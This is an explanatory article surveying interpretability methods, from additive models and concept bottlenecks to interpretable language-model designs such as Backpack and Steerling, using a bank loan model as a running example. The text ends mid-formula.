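# Interpretability by Design, Post-hoc Explanation and Mechanistic Analysis of Generalisation

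## What are the three directions, and what question does each ask?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. It is needed because developers choose a modern model's architecture and training procedure but don't write the method by which it reaches its answers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well, and in most cases nobody knows what method the finished model uses.

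Researchers have responded in roughly three ways. Some build models that people can read from the start. Others take a finished model and explain its decisions one at a time. A more recent group tries to work out the method a network uses internally across a whole class of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that pools the views of 29 researchers from companies, universities and research institutes, divides the work this way. It describes the three directions as sometimes overlapping and roughly following one another in time.

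### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An input, such as a sentence or a row of figures, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by stored weights, sums the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate lists are the network's activations, and they differ from input to input. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation exactly, or overwrite one and rerun the rest of the computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasise how odd it is that the experimenter knows every part of the system to arbitrary precision and still does not understand it.

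The experimenter lacks the right unit of description. Most researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a wheel". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) adds the condition that a feature should not break down into simpler independent factors. Many neurons (a neuron is one entry in a list of activations) carry more than one feature. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, a single neuron may respond to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars.

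Superposition is a leading hypothesis about why this happens. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate the effect in 2022. The model compresses a vector x of, for example, five features into a two-dimensional vector h = Wx, then approximates x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network packs into its two dimensions, because overlap causes little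 error if the overlapping features seldom occur together. Large models are harder to study and do not always use one direction per feature. For example, Bereska and Gavves report work on language models that represent the days of the week around a circle.

A network generalises when it performs correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. It can only do this by learning a regularity that the new inputs share with the old ones. A network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, but it never learns to generalise, because the data contain no regularity that new inputs would share.

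An embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a whole input, and an embedding model is a network that turns texts or images into such vectors so that similar inputs get similar vectors. For example, the vector for "My card was declined" should be close to the one for "the payment did not go through" and far from the one for a soup recipe. A search engine can then compare vectors instead of words. In most embeddings, nearly every coordinate is non-zero and none has an assigned meaning, so a person learns nothing from reading the numbers.

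### One loan model, three ways

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default. Each application lists the applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments and postcode.

Under interpretability by design, the bank uses only models that its staff can read. Sharkey and colleagues list the classic choices as decision trees, linear models and generalised additive models, which add up one separate curve per input. With an additive model, a loan officer can look up how much a third missed payment adds to the score, which is the same for every applicant. The bank could also use a neural network with a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts such as "unstable income" through which every prediction must pass. Sharkey and colleagues give this direction an aim rather than a question, but the question would be something like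 "Can we build a model for this task that people can read?" Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that very large models can be hard to interpret even when they are of a simple type, and that a linear model becomes harder to read when its inputs are highly correlated. Income and debt may well be correlated, and the weight on each would then mean less than it seems to.

Now suppose the bank already runs a large neural network, which has flagged one applicant. Post-hoc explanation tries to answer the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", usually in terms of the inputs. Tools such as LIME and SHAP alter parts of the application and measure how the score changes. They might show that two missed payments raised the score the most, followed by a short job history. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this line of work grew as larger non-linear networks replaced the small readable models,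 and much of the early difficulty was finding methods that could handle the networks' size. Such an explanation may be exactly what the applicant wants, but it may not hold for the next applicant, whose missed payments may count for much less.

Mechanistic analysis starts from the same finished network and asks "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" It relies on the hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues call fundamental in deep learning, that generalisation arises from shared computation. If the network handles thousands of applications with the same internal steps, a researcher who finds those steps has explained the decisions on all of them.

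In the bank's case, the researcher might record activations over many applications and find a direction that seems to stand for "debts heavy relative to income", though it is only a candidate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier could read the debt burden off them. The network must use that information, so that its predictions get worse when the researcher removes it. Misrepresentation must also be possible, so that if the researcher copies the pattern from a heavily indebted applicant into the computation for a debt-free one, the network tends to treat the debt-free applicant as indebted.

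The finding may also be unwelcome. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A loan network could rely on postcodes in a similar way, and score well for years while the pattern lasted. Tests on past applications would not reveal this. An explanation of one decision might, if it ranked postcode near the top for that applicant, but the bank still would not know whether postcode mattered in general.

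### How to compare them

Performance is how accurately a model does its task on unseen inputs. It is mainly a concern for interpretability by design, because a constraint that makes a model readable may also stop it from using something true about the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the resulting loss an "interpretability tax". In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off as historically severe but argue that recent designs show it can be avoided. Explaining a finished model doesn't change its performance, but the work takes computing and researchers' time, and mechanistic analysis takes a good deal of both.

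Flexibility is how easily a method applies to existing models, new tasks and new concepts without retraining. The bank can run SHAP on its current network immediately, but it would have to train an additive model before using one. If it has a concept bottleneck and later decides to add "seasonal work" as a concept, it will probably have to label data and retrain.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the model performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations. People often settle for behavioural faithfulness, which is weaker. Suppose an analyst proposes that the loan network flags anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and this rule reproduces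 every flag from last year. If the network was relying on postcodes, which tracked debt last year, the rule is behaviourally faithful but wrong about the mechanism. It will stop predicting the network's flags once postcodes no longer track debt.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree for all three directions. Even sparse autoencoders, a mechanistic tool that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, only approximate those activations, as Gao and colleagues point out. Models designed to be interpretable have an advantage because their readable parts do the computing. But some of them keep accuracy up by adding a side channel that carries extra information past the readable parts, and to that extent the readable account is incomplete.

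The last criterion is scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a class of inputs. Bereska and Gavves use the terms differently in their table of methods, where a local analysis covers a small part of the network, such as one neuron, and a global analysis covers the whole network. A study of one neuron over a million inputs is therefore local in their sense but global in the first sense.

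### Other ways to divide the field

The division into three directions is not standard. The older scheme has two classes, interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton for this scheme. Gao and colleagues keep two classes in their survey of language models and place sparse autoencoders and causal interventions under post-hoc analysis, with LIME and SHAP.

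Their stated test for the other class, which they call intrinsic, is "causal necessity", which requires the interpretable components to lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. This test may not be enough to separate the two classes. When a researcher overwrites a direction inside an ordinary trained network and the loan score changes, that direction also lies on the computation path. The result still falls outside the intrinsic class because nobody built the direction to be readable. So whether readability is designed in or found afterwards seems to matter more to the classification than the definition suggests.

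Bereska and Gavves explicitly classify methods by timing, but only within mechanistic research. Intrinsic methods shape the model before training, developmental methods follow it during training, and post-hoc methods examine it afterwards. They count an architecture that gives a network cleaner neurons as mechanistic work, so some of what Sharkey and colleagues would call interpretability by design becomes a branch of mechanistic interpretability. For the field as a whole, they use a separate scheme of four paradigms: behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic.

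Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is a third variety alongside the older two. On the classical view, they say, a network is something like an oracle that turns inputs into predictions, and an explanation added later can at best correlate with its behaviour. On their own view, a network that generalises already contains the structure that produces its answers, so an explanation can be right or wrong about that structure. They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories at new predictions would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Likewise, a network's success on unseen data would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They also apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activations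 layer by layer, and those activations pass the tests for representation under intervention, it probably matches what the network does.

This is a decent argument that there is something for mechanistic analysis to find, but a weaker one that it is tidy or that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that models may memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. They also treat the claim that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn as a conjecture, and accept that the whole project depends on some version of it.

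Part of the disagreement is also about what "post-hoc" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it for methods whose explanations seem to correlate statistically with a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues use it for any external tool applied to a trained, fixed model, including experiments that intervene on its internals. If we accept both usages, the two papers disagree less than their classifications imply.

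Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead classify methods by the kind of evidence they provide. They call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims, so a method's class can change with how a researcher uses it. A classifier that reads "heavy debts" off the loan network's activations shows only that the information is present, but it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once the researcher uses the direction it found to alter the network's behaviour. Their comparison has four families of methods (behavioural, input attribution, concept-based and mechanistic) and splits up what other authors treat as design. Concept bottlenecks impose meanings that people chose in advance, whereas sparse or modular networks impose only a structure and learn their own features. Barez and colleagues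 reserve "interpretable-by-design" for the structural kind, but allow that concept bottlenecks could count as mechanistic.

The two-class scheme groups methods by when the analysis happens rather than by the question they ask. This is useful for judging flexibility, since a bank with a finished network can try LIME or mechanistic analysis on it without training a replacement. It is a poor way to judge faithfulness. Gao and colleagues mainly object that post-hoc methods rely on auxiliary approximations of the model. This objection applies to LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around one input. It applies much less to interventions on the network itself, which Gao and colleagues grant have stronger local faithfulness. They object instead that the results of interventions are too fine-grained to add up to a picture of the model's overall behaviour.

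What counts as success depends mainly on the question being asked. An applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs a true account of that decision, even if it applies to no one else. A regulator who wants to know whether the network will still work in a recession needs claims that hold for future applications. "Post-hoc explanation" is a useful name for the first kind of account and "mechanistic analysis" for the second, as long as readers remember that both usually begin with a finished model.

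Even this distinction is not sharp. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that jointly produce some behaviour, trace the computation behind one specific token (a word or piece of a word). If interventions confirm such a trace, it meets both of their criteria for mechanistic work, but it explains only why the model produced that particular output. A researcher who wants to claim that the same circuit handles a whole class of inputs has to test that separately.

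## How are classifiers built to be interpretable, and do they lose accuracy?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably won't. How a developer makes one interpretable depends on the inputs. Income and missed payments already mean something to a loan officer, so the developer only has to restrict how the model combines them, as generalised additive models and sparse decision trees do. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing to a reader, so for images the developer has to train the model to compute meaningful quantities first and then predict from those, as in a concept bottleneck model.

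### Additive models

As a formula, the score of a generalised additive model is:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the value of the i-th input, fᵢ is a curve that training fits to the data, and f₀ is a constant. In a classifier, F is usually the log-odds of the outcome, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns into a probability. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

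Suppose the bank's model has only two inputs and, using invented numbers, f₀ is −2. The curve for missed payments has a height of −0.5 at zero, 0.1 at one, 0.9 at two and 1.3 at three. The curve for debts is at −0.6 when debts are 10% of income, 0 at 30% and 0.8 at 50%. An applicant with two missed payments and debts at 50% of income scores −2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% chance of default. A third missed payment would add 0.4 to the score and raise the chance to 52%. For an applicant with debts at 10%, the third missed payment also adds 0.4, but the chance rises only from 15% to 21%. So the effect on the probability, unlike the effect on the score, depends on the applicant's starting score.

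Missed payments may be a worse sign in people who already have heavy debts. A pairwise term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) can express this, which two separate curves can't. If the term adds 0.5 for applicants with at least two missed payments and debts of 50% or more, the first applicant's score rises to 0.2 and the chance of default to 55%. The loan officer reads this term from a heatmap with one input on each axis. Twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs, so developers normally include only a few.

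The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Boosting means adding many small models one after another, each trained on the remaining error. Boosted trees such as LightGBM and XGBoost do this with decision trees that can use any of the inputs. An EBM instead uses small trees that each use one input, and cycles through the inputs many times. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve.

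These plots show exactly what the model computes, but they may not describe borrowers reliably. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that several additive models can predict equally well and still show clearly different curves, for example when forecasting bike-share demand. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) had already reported that different fitting algorithms gave different insights. If the bank's curve shows risk falling after the fourth missed payment, the officer can be sure that the model uses this dip, but she should check whether other models of similar accuracy also show it before concluding that it holds for real borrowers.

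### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. The bank's tree might flag anyone with at least two missed payments. For everyone else, it might check whether debts exceed 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. The applicant's path through the chart is the explanation of the decision. A path can combine three or more conditions, which an additive model with pairwise terms can't do. But this tree has four endpoints, so it can give only four different predictions.

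Standard algorithms build a decision tree greedily, choosing the test that best separates the data at each step and never revisiting earlier choices. The generalised optimal sparse decision trees (GOSDT) method instead searches over whole trees for the best trade-off between errors and the number of endpoints. The search stays manageable because it discards a whole family of trees once a bound proves that none can beat the best tree found so far. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trees as smaller than greedy ones and competitive in accuracy. GOSDT needs yes-or-no inputs, so a developer first has to split numerical values such as income at thresholds.

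### Is there a price on tabular data?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She wrote that this mostly doesn't reduce accuracy for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex methods tend to do about equally well. She and her co-authors restated the case in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), adding that most benchmarks use static datasets, which nobody cleans or updates after seeing what a model has learned. A bank can revise its data in this way, and an interpretable model makes it easier to notice what needs fixing.

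Older work by Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), gives this view some support. Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular datasets and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. Such a review depends on the datasets and tuning that each original study chose, so a benchmark that treats every method alike is a stronger test.

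Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They tried up to 200 randomly chosen settings for each tunable method, and took the EBM's range of settings from its developers. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses.

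*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. The table shows selected results on the 38 classification datasets. Every method except LimiX-2 combines several tuned versions of the same model.

| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | pretrained tabular model | 1,929 | 4.1% |
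| RealMLP | neural network | 1,464 | 17.7% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,365 | 20.1% |
| EBM | additive model with pairwise terms | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Linear | linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but usually not by much. The difference between the EBM and XGBoost is within the error bars. With default settings, the EBM (1,245) rates slightly higher than XGBoost (1,225) and LightGBM (1,185). So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the methods that were standard when she made it, at least for classification and for an additive model as flexible as the EBM, though a plain linear model loses a lot of accuracy.

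The claim is much weaker when the comparison includes the newest methods. Pretrained tabular models are large neural networks that learn from many tables in advance, then take the bank's past cases as part of their input and predict the new case directly. The gap between LimiX-2, one of these models, and the EBM implies that LimiX-2 would outperform the EBM on about 97% of datasets. A bank that insists on a readable model now gives up more accuracy than it did in 2019 because the alternatives have improved.

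Regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a category, is also harder for the EBM. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets it scores 1,150 against 1,515 for LightGBM, although the error bars are wide. This may be partly because the EBM includes no interactions among more than two features. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) gives the example of noise from an aircraft wing section, which depends jointly on the sound's frequency, the wing's angle and the thickness of the layer of slowed air around it. An additive model limited to pairs can only approximate this joint effect with a sum of single and pairwise effects.

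Their alternative, MJBoost, adds up units of the form g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …). Because g is a curve applied to the sum of the inner curves, the effect of one input depends on all the others in the unit. They can split the trained model exactly into single effects, pairwise effects and a remainder. On 35 regression tasks, MJBoost had a significantly lower error than the EBM on 21 and a higher one on 2, while on 32 tasks with two categories, the two methods were about level. Cheon and colleagues were testing their own method against an EBM with default settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the pattern matches TabArena's results, and suggests that a model for a yes-or-no decision like the bank's loses little accuracy by leaving out three-way interactions.

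The evidence on sparse trees is thinner. TabArena's leaderboard lists no single decision trees. Billa and colleagues tested GOSDT in a comparison of interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but they compared these methods only with one another. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) were clearly ahead for regression, but for classification the ranking depended heavily on the dataset. The classification result is encouraging for anyone who wants a small tree, though it doesn't show how much accuracy a tree loses compared with LightGBM. Billa and colleagues also use "interpretability tax" to mean the much longer training that methods such as GOSDT need to find a compact model, rather than lost accuracy.

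Rudin's condition that the features be meaningful matters because, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, decision trees fall behind neural networks when datasets are very large and features poorly defined. Images are the obvious case, but Rudin and her co-authors claim that interpretable image models needn't lose accuracy either, and give concept bottlenecks as one example.

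### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea with a simple recipe. The developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept, and trains each neuron to match human labels for its concept. The network computes concept scores ĉ = g(x) from the image x, then a prediction ŷ = f(ĉ) from the scores alone. Only the training images need concept labels.

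Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two halves:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns separately to predict those labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets training sacrifice accurate concepts for accurate predictions.

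They tested these bottlenecks on two tasks: grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of a standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5% wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the other two about 24%. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which seems fair for the X-rays but generous for the birds. The networks are also old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

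A bottleneck is attractive mainly because people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the bone spur score with the right value, and the network recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels, which assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes to get a large gain.

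Bottlenecks can also make a network rely less on accidental patterns. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds, the standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

Only the concept scores in the middle of such a model are readable, however. An ordinary deep network still computes them from the pixels. In the X-ray model, even the step from concepts to grade is a small neural network, so the radiologist can see the ten scores and experiment with them but can't read off how much each one counts.

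### What the concept list leaves out

If two X-rays have identical concept scores, a bottleneck must give them the same grade, even if one of them shows a sign of disease that isn't on the list. More generally, a prediction from the concepts can match the best prediction from the image only if the concepts keep everything relevant to the label. This is probably why the X-ray model lost no accuracy, since radiologists use those ten signs to assign the grade. Bird attributes don't determine the species as completely. An embedding whose coordinates people have named in advance has the same limitation.

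One remedy is to add a side channel of extra unnamed numbers z, so that the prediction becomes f(ĉ, z). This restores accuracy because z can carry information missing from the concept list, but z can also duplicate concepts already on it. Suppose the bank's model has a concept for unstable income and an official changes it from yes to no. If z also encodes unstable income, the score may hardly move, and the official will wrongly conclude that income stability didn't matter. Koh and colleagues recognised this problem, and some later designs, including one for language models that Gao and colleagues describe, use additional training to remove concept information from the side channel.

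Information outside the concept list can also influence the prediction without a side channel. Concept scores are numbers, and a small difference in a score, such as 0.71 versus 0.74, can encode something unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this concept leakage. For instance, joint training could make the bank's score for unstable income slightly higher in certain postcodes because this improves the predictions. The loan officer would assume the score reflects only income, when it also depends partly on the applicant's address.

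Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, because overwriting a score deletes the hidden information in it. This seems to have happened in one of Koh and colleagues' experiments. They trained a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, and replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.

### The Clarity study

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tried to measure how far bottlenecks buy accuracy with wrong concepts. They call a model's capacity to do this its flexibility, a different sense from how easily a method applies to new models and tasks. Their metric has three components, each between 0 and 1:

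- **Sparsity** is the share of concepts that are switched off for a given image. A person can check ten active concepts but not a hundred.
- **Precision** is the share of the active concepts that are really present, according to human labels.
- **Accuracy** is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity (S), precision (P) and accuracy (A), 3/(1/S + 1/P + 1/A), so it is low whenever any one of them is low. A model with perfect sparsity and accuracy but a precision of 0.1 scores 0.25.

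Panousis and Marcos tested models on bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and on a set of scene photographs with 102. Some models used an attribute predictor trained on the human labels. Others took their concept scores from CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text and needs no concept labels. A learned selection step then switched most of the concepts off. These are some of the results on birds:

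| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 62% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Trained predictor with "Bernoulli" selection | 77% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| CLIP scores with "ℓ₀" selection | 83% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The most accurate of these models identifies five birds in six but has by far the worst explanations. It activates about 51 attributes per bird, of which only about 8 are correct, a precision of about 0.16. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos show in detail have 28 and 30 true attributes out of 312, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of roughly 0.1, which is not much worse.

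The selection step may explain how. It chooses which concepts to switch on using CLIP's full representation of the image, and it is trained only on whether the predicted species is correct. The pattern of active concepts can therefore encode the species regardless of the concepts' names. Results were similar on the scene photographs, where the CLIP model reached 65% accuracy with a precision of 0.10 and the trained predictor reached 56% accuracy with a precision of 0.35.

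The ranking of the models is less certain than the contrast in precision. The accuracy, sparsity and precision that Panousis and Marcos list for the standard bottleneck give a Clarity of 0.71 under their formula, not 0.63, which would put the standard bottleneck almost level with the best model. The metric also misses some leakage. Precision depends on which concepts are active, but the classifier uses their exact scores, so information hidden in the score of a correct concept does not lower precision. Computing precision also requires human concept labels for every test image, which few datasets have.

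Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (r = 0.97) and with precision alone (0.94). The correlation with accuracy was negative (−0.47) but not statistically significant. Judging by the reported p-values, these correlations rest on only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. But the participants did not find the more accurate models more convincing, and someone who sees only a list of wrong attributes cannot tell that the species is right.

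## Can a large language model be built to be interpretable?

A language model is a kind of classifier. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically around 100,000, as a candidate for the next position. Ten signs of disease are enough to grade a knee X-ray, but nobody can write a short list of concepts that determines the next word of any given text. Developers who want an interpretable language model therefore have to choose which part to make interpretable, and every design so far leaves much of the model as opaque as before.

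Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers, where an operation called attention lets each position use information from other positions. The last layer produces a vector h, called the hidden state, for each position. The model scores a candidate token y by taking the dot product of h and a stored vector W_y for that token. These scores, called logits, are then converted into probabilities. Because each logit is linear in h, a developer who can write h as a sum of meaningful parts can split every logit exactly into contributions from those parts. Two of the main designs, Backpack models and Steerling, rely on this property.

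### Backpack models

In an ordinary transformer, the vector for "bank" starts to mix with its neighbours in the first layer, so nobody can later separate what the word contributed from what the context did. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two apart. The model stores 16 fixed "sense vectors" for each word in its vocabulary, and builds the hidden state as a weighted sum of them:

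h = α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂ + … + αₙ(x)vₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the sense vectors of all the words in the text so far. The weights αᵢ(x) depend on the context x and are never negative. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction without concept labels, and the sense vectors come to specialise in different aspects of a word.

A sense vector is readable because it is the same in every text. A researcher can take its dot product with every W_y once to see which next words that sense makes more likely wherever the word appears. For example, one sense of "bank" might raise the probability of "loan" and "deposit", while another raises that of "river". The researcher can also edit a sense vector to change the word's effect in every text. Gao and colleagues describe later work that corrects a model's behaviour in this way without broadly disturbing its other behaviour.

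Hewitt and colleagues needed 170 million parameters (stored weights) to match the loss (average error in predicting tokens) of an ordinary transformer with 124 million. That is a moderate increase of 37%, though both models are tiny by current standards. A transformer still computes the weights αᵢ(x), so a reader can see that the model relied on the financial sense of "bank" in a certain sentence, but not why.

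Adding fixed vectors may also be too simple. Gao and colleagues point out that it may not capture senses that interact in non-linear ways. For instance, a vector for "hot" plus a vector for "dog" can represent the sausage only if one of the fixed senses already covers that meaning.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Backpack models make the output readable, but Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They kept the usual transformer layout but forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training. They reasoned that neurons carry several unrelated features because each connects to so many others, so a neuron with few connections can't take part in as many computations.

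This method needs no concept labels and produces none. It makes the circuit for a particular task readable. The OpenAI team wrote a set of simple tasks about Python code, such as closing quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task, then examined what was left.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark, skips the text in between and copies the mark's type to the end, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

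At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models can reach the same loss with smaller circuits, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size.

However, the OpenAI team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas large language models have billions. The team also estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. A survey by Gao and colleagues (a different Gao) likewise describes the method as inefficient on current hardware and difficult to scale. Weight sparsity is the most thorough of these designs, but it needs by far the most computing, and the evidence for it comes from tasks that are trivial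 for a programmer.

### CB-LLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck inside it. The bottleneck lets a developer decide in advance which concepts the model should use, which neither a Backpack nor a sparse transformer allows. For a collection of news articles, the concepts include world, sport, business and technology news.

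Four news topics might be enough to sort articles, but writing one takes more information, so CB-LLM adds an unsupervised side path for generating text, like the side channels in some image bottlenecks. Adversarial training is used to stop this path from duplicating the named concepts: a small classifier is trained to recognise the concept from the side path, while the rest of the model is trained to make that classifier fail. If this works, "sport" is present only in the neuron named for it, and switching that neuron off should change the text.

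Sun and colleagues report that CB-LLM classifies text about as accurately as ordinary models, and sometimes more accurately. This agrees with the X-ray results, but it is much weaker evidence about generating text. A reader can see from the named neurons that the model is writing about sport, but the side path has to supply the grammar, the facts and most of the wording. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that concept lists of this kind are far too narrow for training a model on varied text. Their own model has 33,732 named concepts.

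### Steerling

The model is Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs, which also produced all the results for it. It has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs first trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, which took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. It then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, chosen largely to fix weaknesses from the first stage.

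Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose a diffusion model partly because a concept usually spans several words, so it helps to predict those words together.

The training text needed concept labels but was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages in its own words. This produced about 14 million different tags. The company grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained, nearly all of them topics. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text.

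These labels are useful but noisy. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts to new passages at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Guide Labs also showed people lists of words typical of the passages with a given concept. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other participants at 3.50. So the names describe the labelled text fairly well. But the study tested the concept list and not Steerling, and a model can still use a well-named concept for something else.

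The concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the final step that scores tokens. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has its own stored vector, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without assigned meanings. The residual, ε, is the rest of h.

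Each logit is the sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. In a hypothetical example, "mortgage lending" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the one for the token "loan" is 3. The concept then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the logit of "loan". The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a reader has up to 160 concept contributions to examine, plus the residual.

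The labels apply to whole passages, and don't show which words express a concept. If kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, Guide Labs computes the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage as:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

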